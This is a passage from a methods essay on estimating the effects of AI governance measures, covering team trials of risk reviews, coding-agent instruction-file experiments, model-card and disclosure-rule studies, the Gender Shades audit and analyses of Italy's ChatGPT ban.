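| 40 | About 138 billion | Practically zero |

A trial therefore needs at least 12 teams to get below the guidelines' threshold of 0.005, and a company that had to assign ten departments could never do so. Twelve teams are enough only if the actual allocation gives one of the two most favourable results among the 924 possible allocations. An evaluator can obtain a smaller p-value from six teams by assuming that defects follow a particular statistical distribution, but six teams are too few to check that assumption.

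### Matching teams and measuring them beforehand

The company cannot easily create more teams, but it can make the comparison between them less noisy, for example by pairing teams with similar past defects and randomising within each pair. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, note that matching can make the groups more comparable when a trial has few clusters. If the averages of paired teams correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the comparison and lowers the minimum detectable effect from 0.49 to roughly 0.34.

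Pairing teams on a trait unrelated to defects gains nothing and reduces the number of possible random allocations, which matters in small trials. Six teams in three pairs have only 2³ = 8 possible allocations, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, compared with 0.10 without pairing. A paired trial needs 18 teams to get below 0.005. Companies also reorganise often, and if one team in a pair disappears, a strictly paired analysis loses the other as well.

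The company could instead measure every team's defects before the lottery and adjust for them in the analysis. If a team's earlier and later averages have a correlation of r, adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r². With an r of 0.7, the minimum detectable effect falls to about 0.35, nearly as low as doubling the number of teams would bring it. Subtracting the earlier score from the later one is riskier because it multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). With an r of 0.3, subtraction raises the variance by 40%, while adjustment still lowers it by 9%.

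A baseline is useful only if it predicts later defects. Last year's scores may be a poor predictor for a team that has since replaced half its members or handed most of its coding to AI. Testers should finish measuring the baseline before teams are randomly assigned, since a team that knows a review is coming may start fixing things early. If the company has already paired teams by past defects, adjusting for the same figures adds little.

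### Introducing the review in random order

If managers insist that every team eventually gets the review, the company can run a stepped-wedge trial, in which teams start at different times in a random order. *The batched stepped wedge design* recommends this approach for interventions that nobody can withdraw once they are in place, such as training. A stepped-wedge trial may also need fewer teams than an ordinary cluster trial, because it compares each team with its own past as well as with other teams.

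The company might add ten teams per quarter, but defects may change over the same period for other reasons. For example, better coding tools could steadily reduce defects in every team even if the review is useless.

| Quarter | Teams with the review | Teams without it | Average defects per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 6 |

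Teams averaged 7 defects per quarter with the review and 9 without it. A simple comparison would suggest that the review prevented two defects per team per quarter. Comparing teams within the same quarter gives the correct answer, zero. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, a reporting standard, therefore recommends that researchers state whether and how they adjusted for time.

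The review's effect may also depend on how long a team has used it. Nickless, Voysey and colleagues (2018) distinguish calendar time from exposure time in *Mixed effects approach to the analysis of the stepped wedge*, because a successful intervention's effects may accumulate. Reviewers might catch little in their first quarter and much more in their fourth. An analysis that assumes a constant effect could then misstate the long-run benefit. Only the first ten teams would provide evidence about a full year of reviews.

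Teams waiting for their turn may also start the intervention early. In *Accounting for confounding by time, early intervention adoption, and time-varying effect modification*, Rennert, Heo and colleagues (2021) address this problem for a proposed trial on opioid deaths. Keeping start dates secret would help, but participants may want to know the date so they can prepare (*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*).

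Workplaces can run such trials. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes a feasibility study that randomly assigned 11 contact centres to five start sequences for a health programme, with waits of up to 12 months. The order has to be random because, if managers send the most troubled teams first, those teams may improve simply because an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a more normal one. Hargreaves and colleagues discuss investigators who considered randomising hospital wards in a similar design but decided against it for ethical and logistical reasons.

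### Switching the review on and off

In a crossover trial, each team spends some periods with the intervention and some without it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in December 2024, gives a hypothetical example in which 12 officials assess grant applications over 20 working days. Each day, six officials chosen at random can use an AI tool that flags possible fraud. The guidance counts 60 officer-days in each group, but six officials over 20 days makes 120. Because every official works under both conditions, stable differences between officials largely cancel out.

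The guidance warns that going back and forth could confuse the officials and make the test less realistic. With a risk review, the more serious problem is that engineers remember what they learned. Suppose teams have 12 defects a month without a review and 6 with one, but the lessons keep the number down to 9 in the months after the review stops. The trial would then measure an effect of 3 instead of 6. Leaving a gap between periods helps only if the lessons fade, and the company presumably wants them to last.

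Teams could also delay a risky release until a month without a review. Switching works better for an intervention such as an automatic warning that appears when an engineer uses sensitive data, because the warning has less lasting effect after the company turns it off. The company could randomise the warning separately for each dataset, though an engineer who has seen it once may remember it when using a dataset without it.

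### Encouraging teams to volunteer

If a company cannot deny any team the review, perhaps because it already offers one, it can still randomise encouragement by giving a randomly chosen half of the teams a reserved appointment with a reviewer and help with the paperwork. The UK guidance lists this alongside randomising access and timing.

Suppose that 20% of releases in the ordinary group go through the review, compared with 60% in the encouraged group, and that serious defects appear in 12% and 10% of releases respectively. Encouragement reduced defective releases by 2 percentage points by moving 40% of releases into the review. If it had no other effect on defects, the review reduced the risk for those releases by

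2 / 0.40 = 5 percentage points.

This calculation also assumes that encouragement did not discourage any team from having the review. The assumption that encouragement affected releases only through the review is harder to defend. If a message about risk made engineers more careful and prevented 1 percentage point of defective releases by itself, the review accounts for the remaining 1 point, and its true effect is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 percentage points. A neutral offer of an appointment is therefore a better form of encouragement than an emotive message about safety.

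Encouragement trials need large samples. Detecting a fall from 12% to 10% takes about 3,800 releases in each group, compared with about 540 for a fall from 12% to 7%, before allowing for similarity between releases from the same team. The result also applies only to releases that were reviewed because of the encouragement. It doesn't directly measure the effect on teams that would refuse review unless it were compulsory, and their refusal may be the company's main reason for considering a mandate.

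### Choosing an outcome the review does not alter

The review itself finds defects, so the company cannot use its own defect log as the outcome. Suppose a team without the review releases 10 serious defects and records 4 of them, while a team with it releases 7 and records 6. Recorded defects are 50% higher with the review, even though actual defects are 30% lower. The outside testers avoid this problem if they spend the same hours on every product and use the same tests.

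The company also needs to measure the review's mistakes, such as blocking a safe release. An evaluator should count wrongly blocked releases per project enrolled, not per release blocked. In the UK guidance's grant example, officials with the AI tool reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officials without it reject 5% of a similar number. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections on appeal in both groups, from which the guidance wrongly concludes that the tool did not lead to more rejections of legitimate applications. Officials with the tool rejected twice as many applications, so the same share means twice as many errors. If applicants overturned 10% of rejections, officials with the tool would have wrongly rejected at least 200 people, compared with 100 in the other group.

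*The stepped wedge trial design*, a systematic review, raises particular concern about assessors of subjective outcomes knowing which groups had the intervention. The company can keep its testers from knowing by removing review documents from the product before testing and presenting products in random order. At the end, it can ask testers to guess each product's group. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, something revealed the assignment.

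Inconsistent testers also make effects harder to find. If 40% of the variation in scores is random disagreement, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations appears as about 0.39. Averaging two independent testers' scores reduces that share to 25% and raises the observed effect to 0.43.

The company's record of changes to the review should also cover the AI tools each team uses. If the reviewed teams got a new coding model first, that alone could produce the whole difference between them and the other teams.

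Finally, the company should publicly register its plan before the lottery, naming one main outcome, the smallest improvement that would justify the review's cost, and the method of analysis. Otherwise an evaluator could try several outcomes and report whichever looks best. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* describes a similar precaution in an experiment with coding agents. Researchers screened modified versions of an agent, picked the three that had beaten the unmodified version, and retested them on new tasks with the rules and analysis fixed in advance.

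| Modified agent | Tasks solved in screening, modified and unmodified | Tasks solved in the retest, modified and unmodified | Gain in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 and 19 of 96 | 62 and 63 of 288 | −0.35 points |
| Second | 22 and 21 of 96 | 101 and 103 of 512 | −0.39 points |
| Third | 25 and 20 of 96 | 118 and 97 of 512 | +4.10 points |

The first version had the largest lead in screening, but the lead disappeared. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that the researchers applied their rule only once to each version, so they could not keep retesting until they got a favourable result.

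### AI agents as experimental units

Experiments on coding agents avoid many of the difficulties of experiments on teams. A researcher can return a project to exactly the same state and run the same agent with and without a rule, which comes close to observing both potential outcomes. No memory carries over between runs, and the treated runs have no contact with the control runs. The runs are also cheap. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 5,000 of them for about $2,000.

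Most of these experiments concern instruction files, plain-text documents that an agent reads at the start of a session. They specify, for example, which tests to run or which files to leave alone. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) notes that some researchers think these files carry policy, much as a company handbook does.

Coding agents usually follow a simple rule, though not reliably. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told agents to begin every function, a small unit of code, with a particular comment. None of the 524 functions written without the instruction file had the comment, compared with 67.7% of those written with a file containing the instruction. Varying the file's length, the rule's position, the number of files or whether another file contradicted the rule had no detectable effect. Compliance varied much more by task,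 from 45% when agents reorganised an existing sidebar to 84% when they created a button.

The study's 16,050 functions come from 1,650 sessions, and functions from the same session resemble each other, as teammates' components do. McMillan's main analysis allows for this. One newer model also showed a form of dropout, sometimes asking a question instead of producing code. It produced code in 82 of 100 sessions with an instruction file but in only 30 of 50 without one. This did little harm because compliance without the file was zero, but it could bias the comparison in a study of defects.

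Following a rule does not guarantee a better result. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on the same tasks with and without instruction files. The agents followed the instructions, using one recommended tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more files, which raised costs by over 20% on average. Yet their success rate did not change significantly. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21), and AI-written files lowered it slightly.

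The evidence is mixed on whether instruction files reduce agents' running time and use of text. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study by Lulla and others in which the files reduced both. Differences between the projects studied may explain some of the disagreement. Gloaguen and colleagues tested developers' own files on 138 tasks from only 12 projects, so their sample of tasks is fairly large but their sample of files is small. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) has just 12 tasks from three projects, and repeating each task several times does not add tasks or projects to the sample.

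Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows why thousands of runs can still give weak evidence. They used 1,500 runs to find 58 tasks that their agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, then tested the agent on those tasks with no rules and with seven different sets of rules. It solved 50.0% without rules, and 63.8% both with rules the researchers had carefully chosen and with rule files drawn at random from the internet. No single set's improvement was statistically significant, but all seven did better than no rules, which the researchers calculated would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time.

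That calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, although all seven use the same 58 runs without rules. If rules made no difference, the condition without rules would still rank last of the eight conditions about one time in eight. In the researchers' next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules, averaged over three attempts. Only two of the seven rule sets would have looked better than that figure, and four would have looked worse.

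The finding in the paper's title, that prohibitions help and positive instructions hurt, is also tentative. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules one at a time and tested the agent on 35 tasks. They classed a rule as helpful or harmful if removing it changed the success rate by more than 5 points, a net change of at least two tasks. All three helpful rules were prohibitions and all four harmful ones were positive instructions, but the pattern disappears with a threshold of 10 points. The researchers present the pattern as a reason for further testing.

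Even a conclusive result about agents would not show how a rule affects an organisation. An agent told "do not change unrelated files" has no manager pressing it to finish, has no colleagues whose objections it must answer, and cannot time a difficult release to avoid a particular reviewer. A thousand runs of one model are also more like repeated observations of one unusual employee than a sample of a thousand employees. Simulating a whole company with agents would not solve these problems, because the results might depend on how the simulation is worded. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) warns that changing only the model or the background description can alter simulated behaviour.

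In practice, people also keep rewriting the rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a developer who recorded 118 failures by coding agents, nearly all within six weeks, and kept adding rules and automatic checks in response. Only four were violations of a rule. An experiment with a fixed rules file estimates the effect of that file, but an organisation also needs to know whether its way of revising the file works.

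For the company with 40 teams, agents are most useful before the trial. If the company's review includes an automated check of each release, it could test several versions of the check on old releases with known defects and discard the versions that miss too many. It would still need a trial with the teams to find out whether engineers fix the defects the check reports or just learn to write code that passes it.

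## Non-randomised comparisons across companies and published models

A researcher outside a company cannot randomly assign its teams to an intervention, but can often compare what the company publishes or sells before and after a change. Such comparisons are inexpensive and concern real products. They also require a comparison group whose outcomes would have changed in the same way as the company's without the intervention, and existing studies vary widely in how well they provide one.

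*Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that model cards on Hugging Face have a median of 451 words for models with many downloads and 234 for the rest. As with the dataset pages that Yang analysed, the documentation could be a cause of popularity or a result of it. Liang and colleagues, who took the 2022 census of model cards, tried to separate these explanations by writing cards for other people's models and measuring the change in downloads.

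### Adding cards to 42 models

The models were among the 5,000 most downloaded on the platform, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 models, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week. For comparison, they used 92 models that met the same conditions but received no new card.

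Liang and colleagues compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, dividing each model's figures by its own earlier average so that a few very popular models would not dominate. In the first batch, downloads of the treated models rose by 2.2% and downloads of the controls by 2.4%. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2 percentage points.

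The controls suggest that downloads would have risen by about 2.2% even without the cards. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the observed 2.2% increase to the cards.

The same calculation can be written as a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Treated × After) + error.

Y is a model's downloads relative to its earlier average. Treated is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others. After is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before it.

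| Coefficient | Meaning | First batch |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average of the control models before the upload | 1 |
| β₁ | Treated minus control models before the upload | 0 |
| β₂ | Change in the control models | 0.024 |
| β₃ | Extra change in the treated models, which is the estimated effect | −0.002 |

The first two values follow from dividing each model's downloads by its own earlier average. The regression gives the same answer as the subtraction, but it also provides a confidence interval and lets a researcher add more periods or other characteristics of the models.

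### The parallel-trends assumption

Difference-in-differences does not require the two groups to start at the same level. It requires that, without the intervention, they would have changed by the same amount on average. This is the parallel-trends assumption. When it fails, the error goes straight into the estimate:

estimate = average effect on the treated group + (change the treated group would have had anyway − change in the control group).

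If the 42 models were already gaining popularity, and their downloads would have grown by 5% in those weeks without the cards while downloads of the controls stayed level, the cards would appear to raise downloads by 5 percentage points even if they had no effect.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose treated models average 10,000 downloads a week and controls 1,000, and a holiday cuts both by 10%. The percentage changes are the same, so the estimated effect is zero. But in absolute terms, the treated models lose an average of 1,000 downloads a week and the controls 100, so the cards appear to have reduced downloads of each treated model by an average of 900 a week. Percentages are the natural choice here, but a researcher should choose the scale before seeing which one gives the more interesting result.

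### Two batches with conflicting results

In the second batch, downloads of the treated models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%). Downloads of the control models did not change significantly, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

The first batch was large enough to reveal a 29-point effect. It had more treated models, and the intervals for its two groups imply that the difference between them was between roughly −4 and +4 points.

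Liang and colleagues describe the overall effect as moderate, but that depends on how one combines the batches. If the second control group did not change, giving every treated model equal weight produces an average effect of about 11 points. Weighting each batch by its statistical precision produces about 1 point, because downloads fluctuated much less in the first batch. Either average mostly hides the large disagreement between the two batches' estimates.

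The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday obscured the effect in the first batch, since people download fewer models over a holiday. But Thanksgiving, on 24 November 2022, fell within three weeks of the upload of both batches. A holiday should also reduce downloads of the control models, but those rose in the first batch. Even a real slump would hide only part of the effect. If the holiday cut all downloads by 20%, cards that raised downloads by 29% would still produce a difference of 23 points. The researchers also offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they could have offered it just as easily if the second batch had been the disappointing one.

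Other events may have affected a few of the 16 models in the second batch. For example, a popular tutorial might have recommended one of them. ChatGPT also came out on 30 November, within the follow-up period of both batches, and could have changed interest in some kinds of model more than others. With so few models, the effects of such events may not balance out between the batches.

### Who received a card, and what downloads measure

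Liang and colleagues state that they sampled the control models randomly, but say only that they "sampled" the treated ones, and do not describe randomly dividing one list into two groups. This matters because a person choosing models to document would naturally prefer those with enough public information to fill a card, and well-supported models may grow faster than neglected ones. It is also unclear how the team divided the 42 models between the two batches.

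The researchers decided which models got a card, so they could easily have chosen 42 of the 134 by lottery. The 42 cards took about 28 hours to write, so 400 would take roughly seven working weeks. A trial with 400 treated and 400 control models could detect an effect of about 2 points if downloads fluctuated as they did in the first batch, or about 7 points if they fluctuated as in the second. Liang and colleagues recommend larger randomised studies.

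Randomisation would not prevent interference between models. If users choose a model with a card over a similar one without, the control model loses a download for every one the treated model gains. The measured difference would then be twice the treated model's gain, although total downloads had not changed. Assigning cards to whole groups of competing models would reduce this problem.

Downloads are a poor proxy for responsible use. Suppose that 1,000 people a week download a model and 100 of them want it for medical diagnosis, for which it is unsafe. If the model card leads those 100 to decide against it, downloads fall by 10% even though the card has worked as intended. A card that makes the model sound impressive might raise downloads by attracting more people with unsuitable projects. Most ordinary cards give users little reason to turn away. Of those with a section on uses, only 8.1%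 discuss misapplications. A better study would test whether people who downloaded a model can name its main restriction, or whether the products they built comply with it.

### Testing the assumption on earlier dates

The data cannot prove the parallel-trends assumption, but a researcher can look for signs that it is false.

Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends before the intervention. For the model cards, this would mean plotting weekly downloads for several months before November 2022. Three weeks are too few to distinguish a trend from ordinary fluctuation.

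Placebo dates can quantify this check. The researcher pretends that the cards went up on, say, 12 September and compares the three weeks before and after that date. The difference should be close to zero. Every placebo period has to end before the real upload, or the cards could affect the result. Repeating this for many dates shows how large a difference can arise without the cards. If placebo differences of 25 points are common, the 29% rise in the second batch is not unusual.

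Researchers can also examine an outcome that the intervention should not affect. For example, automated scripts download models without anyone opening the page, so a new model card should hardly change the number of scripted downloads, at least at first. If scripted downloads rose as much as downloads by people who had visited the page, something other than the card probably caused the increase.

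Passing these checks is reassuring only if they could have detected a problem. Suppose the treated group drifts downwards by 1.4% a month relative to the controls. The gap changes by about 15% over the 11 months before an intervention, which is easy to miss if each monthly estimate is uncertain by 20% either way. Comparing the year before with the year after would still show a spurious fall of about 16%.

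### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

On 29 August 2023, the crowdfunding website Kickstarter began requiring people raising money for a project to disclose how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used this change to estimate how disclosure affects fundraising. Their sample was 35,832 projects that ended within about a year of the rule. They classified a project as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of about 130 keywords, and used the remaining projects as controls.

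AI-related projects raised about 25% more than comparable projects before the rule and about 25% less afterwards. Wang and Liang estimate that the rule reduced the money raised by 39.8%, with a confidence interval from roughly 28% to 49%, and the number of backers by 23.9%. They also compared the groups month by month and found no significant difference in their trends during the year before the rule. This check covers a much longer period than three weeks of downloads would allow, and it includes the months after ChatGPT's release, when attitudes to AI were already changing quickly.

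The design still has the weakness that it compares different Kickstarter projects before and after the rule, whereas Liang and colleagues' model-card study followed the same models throughout. If the rule discouraged established artists from using AI, or if cheaper tools brought in many hasty projects during 2024, the average AI-related project would raise less even if backers ignored the disclosures. Growing hostility to AI-generated art could have the same effect. A rival platform without a disclosure rule would provide a placebo test. If funding for its AI-related projects fell as much over the same period, Kickstarter's rule was probably not the cause.

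It is also uncertain which projects were treated. The keywords matched 1,185 of the 1,220 projects that disclosed AI use, but apparently many others too. If AI-related projects were as common after the rule as in the whole sample, only about 39% of them disclosed AI use. Some creators may have ignored the rule, and others may have used no AI, since the keywords include Claude, Gemini and LLaMA, which could also refer to a person, a star sign or an animal. The 39.8% is therefore an average over projects that mostly made no disclosure, although Wang and Liang present it as the loss among projects that disclosed. If disclosure were the only cause of the fall, projects that disclosed would have had to lose about 73%, which seems very large.

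Wang and Liang supplemented this analysis with four randomised online experiments, with 318 participants in total. Participants were more willing to support a project when its disclosure clearly explained how the creator used AI (4.8 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale), and less willing when the disclosure was gushing. Because every participant read some disclosure, the experiments provide evidence about how to write one but cannot confirm that requiring disclosure reduces funding.

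### Rules without a clear before and after

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) uses far more data than the Kickstarter study but has a weaker design. It covers 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Statistical signs of AI-written text grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy, so He and Bu conclude that the policies have not slowed adoption.

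He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy. They collected the policies in January 2025 and again in October, and nearly 800 more journals required disclosure by the second date. A journal counted as having a policy could have adopted it only weeks before the first collection, so that nearly all its papers in the study came before the policy. Without starting dates, the researchers could not compare each journal's papers before and after its own policy, and one would expect parallel growth if many policies were recent. They acknowledge that their results do not necessarily mean that the policies are ineffective.

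The amount of AI-written text is also an odd measure of success, because only 27 of the journals prohibited AI and 3,556 allowed it if authors disclosed it. Disclosure is a better measure. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text the researchers could search, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, and He and Bu suggest that policies may be encouraging some authors to disclose. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis does not establish this. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, about the share expected if policies made no difference, provided that these journals also published about 70% of the papers.

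Research on Steam, an online shop for video games, shows how a poor comparison group can make a precise estimate misleading. Steam has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports a gap of 11.9 points in player reception between games with a disclosure and a control group, with a confidence interval from 8.7 to 14.4. But the control games were unusually well liked, all scoring above 80% with a median of 97.8%, and the paper rightly does not interpret the gap as an effect of disclosure. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) compares games that are more alike and finds more criticism of AI in negative reviews of those with a disclosure. Players may be reacting to the disclosure or to AI-generated art they noticed themselves. Comparing reviews of the same games from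 before and after the disclosure appeared would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### Naming companies in a public audit

The best-known comparison of this kind between AI companies concerns Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) on more than 1,200 photographs of members of parliament, chosen to include many women and people with dark skin. All three products were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but made many mistakes about darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017 and published the results, naming the companies, in February 2018.

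*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the original audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
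| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Not measured | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Not measured | 6.6% |

The three named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. By August 2018, all three had lower error rates for these women than either of the other two companies.

This outcome is much closer to the harm of interest than downloads or completed documents are. But the study is not a difference-in-differences, because that requires four averages and the researchers had only three. Amazon and Kairos might have improved just as much during those 15 months. We can at least calculate what the missing average would have to be for that to be true.

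| Assumed average error for darker-skinned women at Amazon and Kairos, May 2017 | Their change by August 2018 | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 26.9% (no change) | 0 | −22.5 points |
| 30.0% (same as the named companies) | −3.1 points | −19.4 points |
| 40% | −13.1 points | −9.4 points |
| 50% (guessing at random) | −23.1 points | +0.6 points |

Amazon and Kairos could have improved at least as fast as the named companies only if they had started out guessing these women's gender more or less at random. That is unlikely, so the named companies probably did improve faster, but the size of the difference is unknown because measurements are missing.

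The audit did not necessarily cause the faster improvement. The three named companies may already have been improving at a different rate. Even if a lottery had chosen which three of the five companies to name, those three would have had the lowest errors in August 2018 by chance one time in ten. The selection was not random. The original audit chose companies partly for their market share, and Raji and Buolamwini added Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the audit and Amazon because police were using its product. Kairos was therefore a partly treated control, which would tend to make the audit's effect look smaller.

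The companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the published paper contained enough information to assemble a similar set, as IBM did. A company could have tuned its product to recognise parliamentarians without improving it much for everyone else. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found, because it counted only cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. A second set of photographs, kept secret until the follow-up, would have given a better measure of progress.

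### Evidence that the audit caused the improvements

The timing and pattern of the improvements fit a causal explanation. IBM released a new version 66 days after the companies received the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. The improvements were largest for darker-skinned women, for whom the audit had found the most errors. Errors for lighter-skinned men, a group the audit gave companies no reason to work on, fell by at most 0.3 points. This is a weak placebo test, because those errors were already below 1% and had almost no room to fall. Changes in a different function of the same software, such as estimating age, would have been a more informative placebo.

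Microsoft announced that its new version addressed "recent concerns" about accuracy across skin tones, and linked to the Gender Shades project. The company had collected new training data with particular attention to skin tone, gender and age. This is good evidence that the audit, or the publicity around it, influenced the work.

In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (February 2018), IBM's Ruchir Puri says the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. By his account, the work began around mid-2017, about half a year before IBM received the audit results. Puri adds that IBM addressed Buolamwini's questions directly, including her set of photographs. The audit may therefore have affected how IBM tested the model and when it announced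 it, while much of the improvement would have come anyway.

Megvii, whose product improved the most, had not commented publicly on whether it would respond, according to Fortune (2018). It may have responded quietly, or made a statement in Chinese that the researchers missed because they relied on English-language sources. Either way, what a company says about an audit does not reliably show how much the audit changed its product.

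The audit appears to have contributed to the improvements, clearly at Microsoft and less certainly at the other two companies, but nobody can estimate well by how much. The results also do not extend to other uses of face recognition. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

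A future audit could produce much stronger evidence at little extra cost. The auditors could test ten companies, tell each one privately about its faults, and draw lots to decide which five to name publicly first and which five to name six months later. Comparing the groups after six months would show what publicity adds to a private warning. The comparison would understate the effect if the unnamed companies hurried to fix their own products after seeing competitors criticised, and Raji and Buolamwini believe such competitive pressure is one reason public audits work. Auditors who cannot delay publication should at least test the companies they do not plan to name, because they cannot measure a product after its maker has replaced it.

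## Estimating the effects of AI laws

A law states when it starts and whom it covers, which often gives researchers a clearer comparison than a company's voluntary change does. But legislators do not choose places or dates at random, so every design needs an assumption about what would have happened without the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plans an evaluation of India's data protection act, whose main provisions start in 2026 and 2027, using several designs that also apply to AI laws.

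| What the law provides | Design | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| A start date | Interrupted time series | The earlier trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time |
| A border | Difference-in-differences | Outcomes on both sides would have changed by the same amount |
| A border around one unusual jurisdiction | Synthetic control | A mix of other jurisdictions that matched it before the law would have gone on matching it |
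| A size or compute threshold | Regression discontinuity | Firms just above and just below the line are alike and cannot choose their side |
| Different start dates in different states | Staggered difference-in-differences | The timing is unrelated to how outcomes would have changed anyway |

### Start dates and borders

An interrupted time series needs data from only one place. The researcher projects the trend from before the law into the period after it, then compares the projection with what happened. Suppose complaints about automated hiring rise steadily from 100 in January to 155 in December, a law takes effect the next month, and complaints average 170 a month over its first year. That is a third more than the previous year's average of 127.5. But if the trend had continued, complaints would have averaged 187.5 a month, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 17.5 a month.

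A before-and-after comparison is only as reliable as its projection of what would have happened without the law, and trends in AI seldom stay steady for two years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises this problem for India, where the act takes effect just as firms are adopting generative AI and AI agents. It recommends comparing Indian firms, before and after the act takes effect, with firms in places that adopted the technology without the regulation.

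When no single country is a good match, synthetic control builds a comparison from several. For example, a mix of 60% Canada and 40% Japan might have tracked Australia's number of AI start-ups for ten years before an Australian law. The gap that opens between Australia and the mix after the law is the estimated effect. This estimate is more convincing if the earlier match was long and close, and almost meaningless if it was poor.

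### Three estimates of Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after responding to those concerns. The ban was issued under data protection law, and it removed an AI tool instead of making one safer. Still, it was unusually sudden, so hardly anyone could prepare for it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimated the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban within three weeks of its start, using software developers' public activity on the code-sharing website GitHub. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) later replaced that estimate with a larger analysis. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period. All three papers use difference-in-differences.

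| | First version, 2023 | Revised version, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period for the main estimate | 2 working days before, 2 after | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Estimated effect of the ban | Software releases down about 50% | No significant overall change in output | Output down 6.4% |

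The evidence for the 50% figure was weak from the start. On an average day, 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation released a version of their software, and the ban appeared to lower this share by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, for two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity separately for developers with and without an affiliation, and this was the only significant result of the eight. If the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

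In the revised version, the chance that a developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points from an average of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +2.1. Most surprisingly, less experienced developers' output and quality both increased without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the chatbot of early 2023 gave these developers code with faults they could not easily recognise. Bonabi and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that access raised novices' productivity the most.

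Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short, because software development goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. They may well be right, and the teams also used different measures, since one recorded whether a developer was active and the other counted contributions. But a longer period gives unrelated events more time to affect the results. Italy and Portugal, but not France, have a public holiday on 25 April, which fell on a Tuesday in 2023. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for official working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off. If everybody in one country did so, its output would fall by more than 5% in a month with 18 working days.

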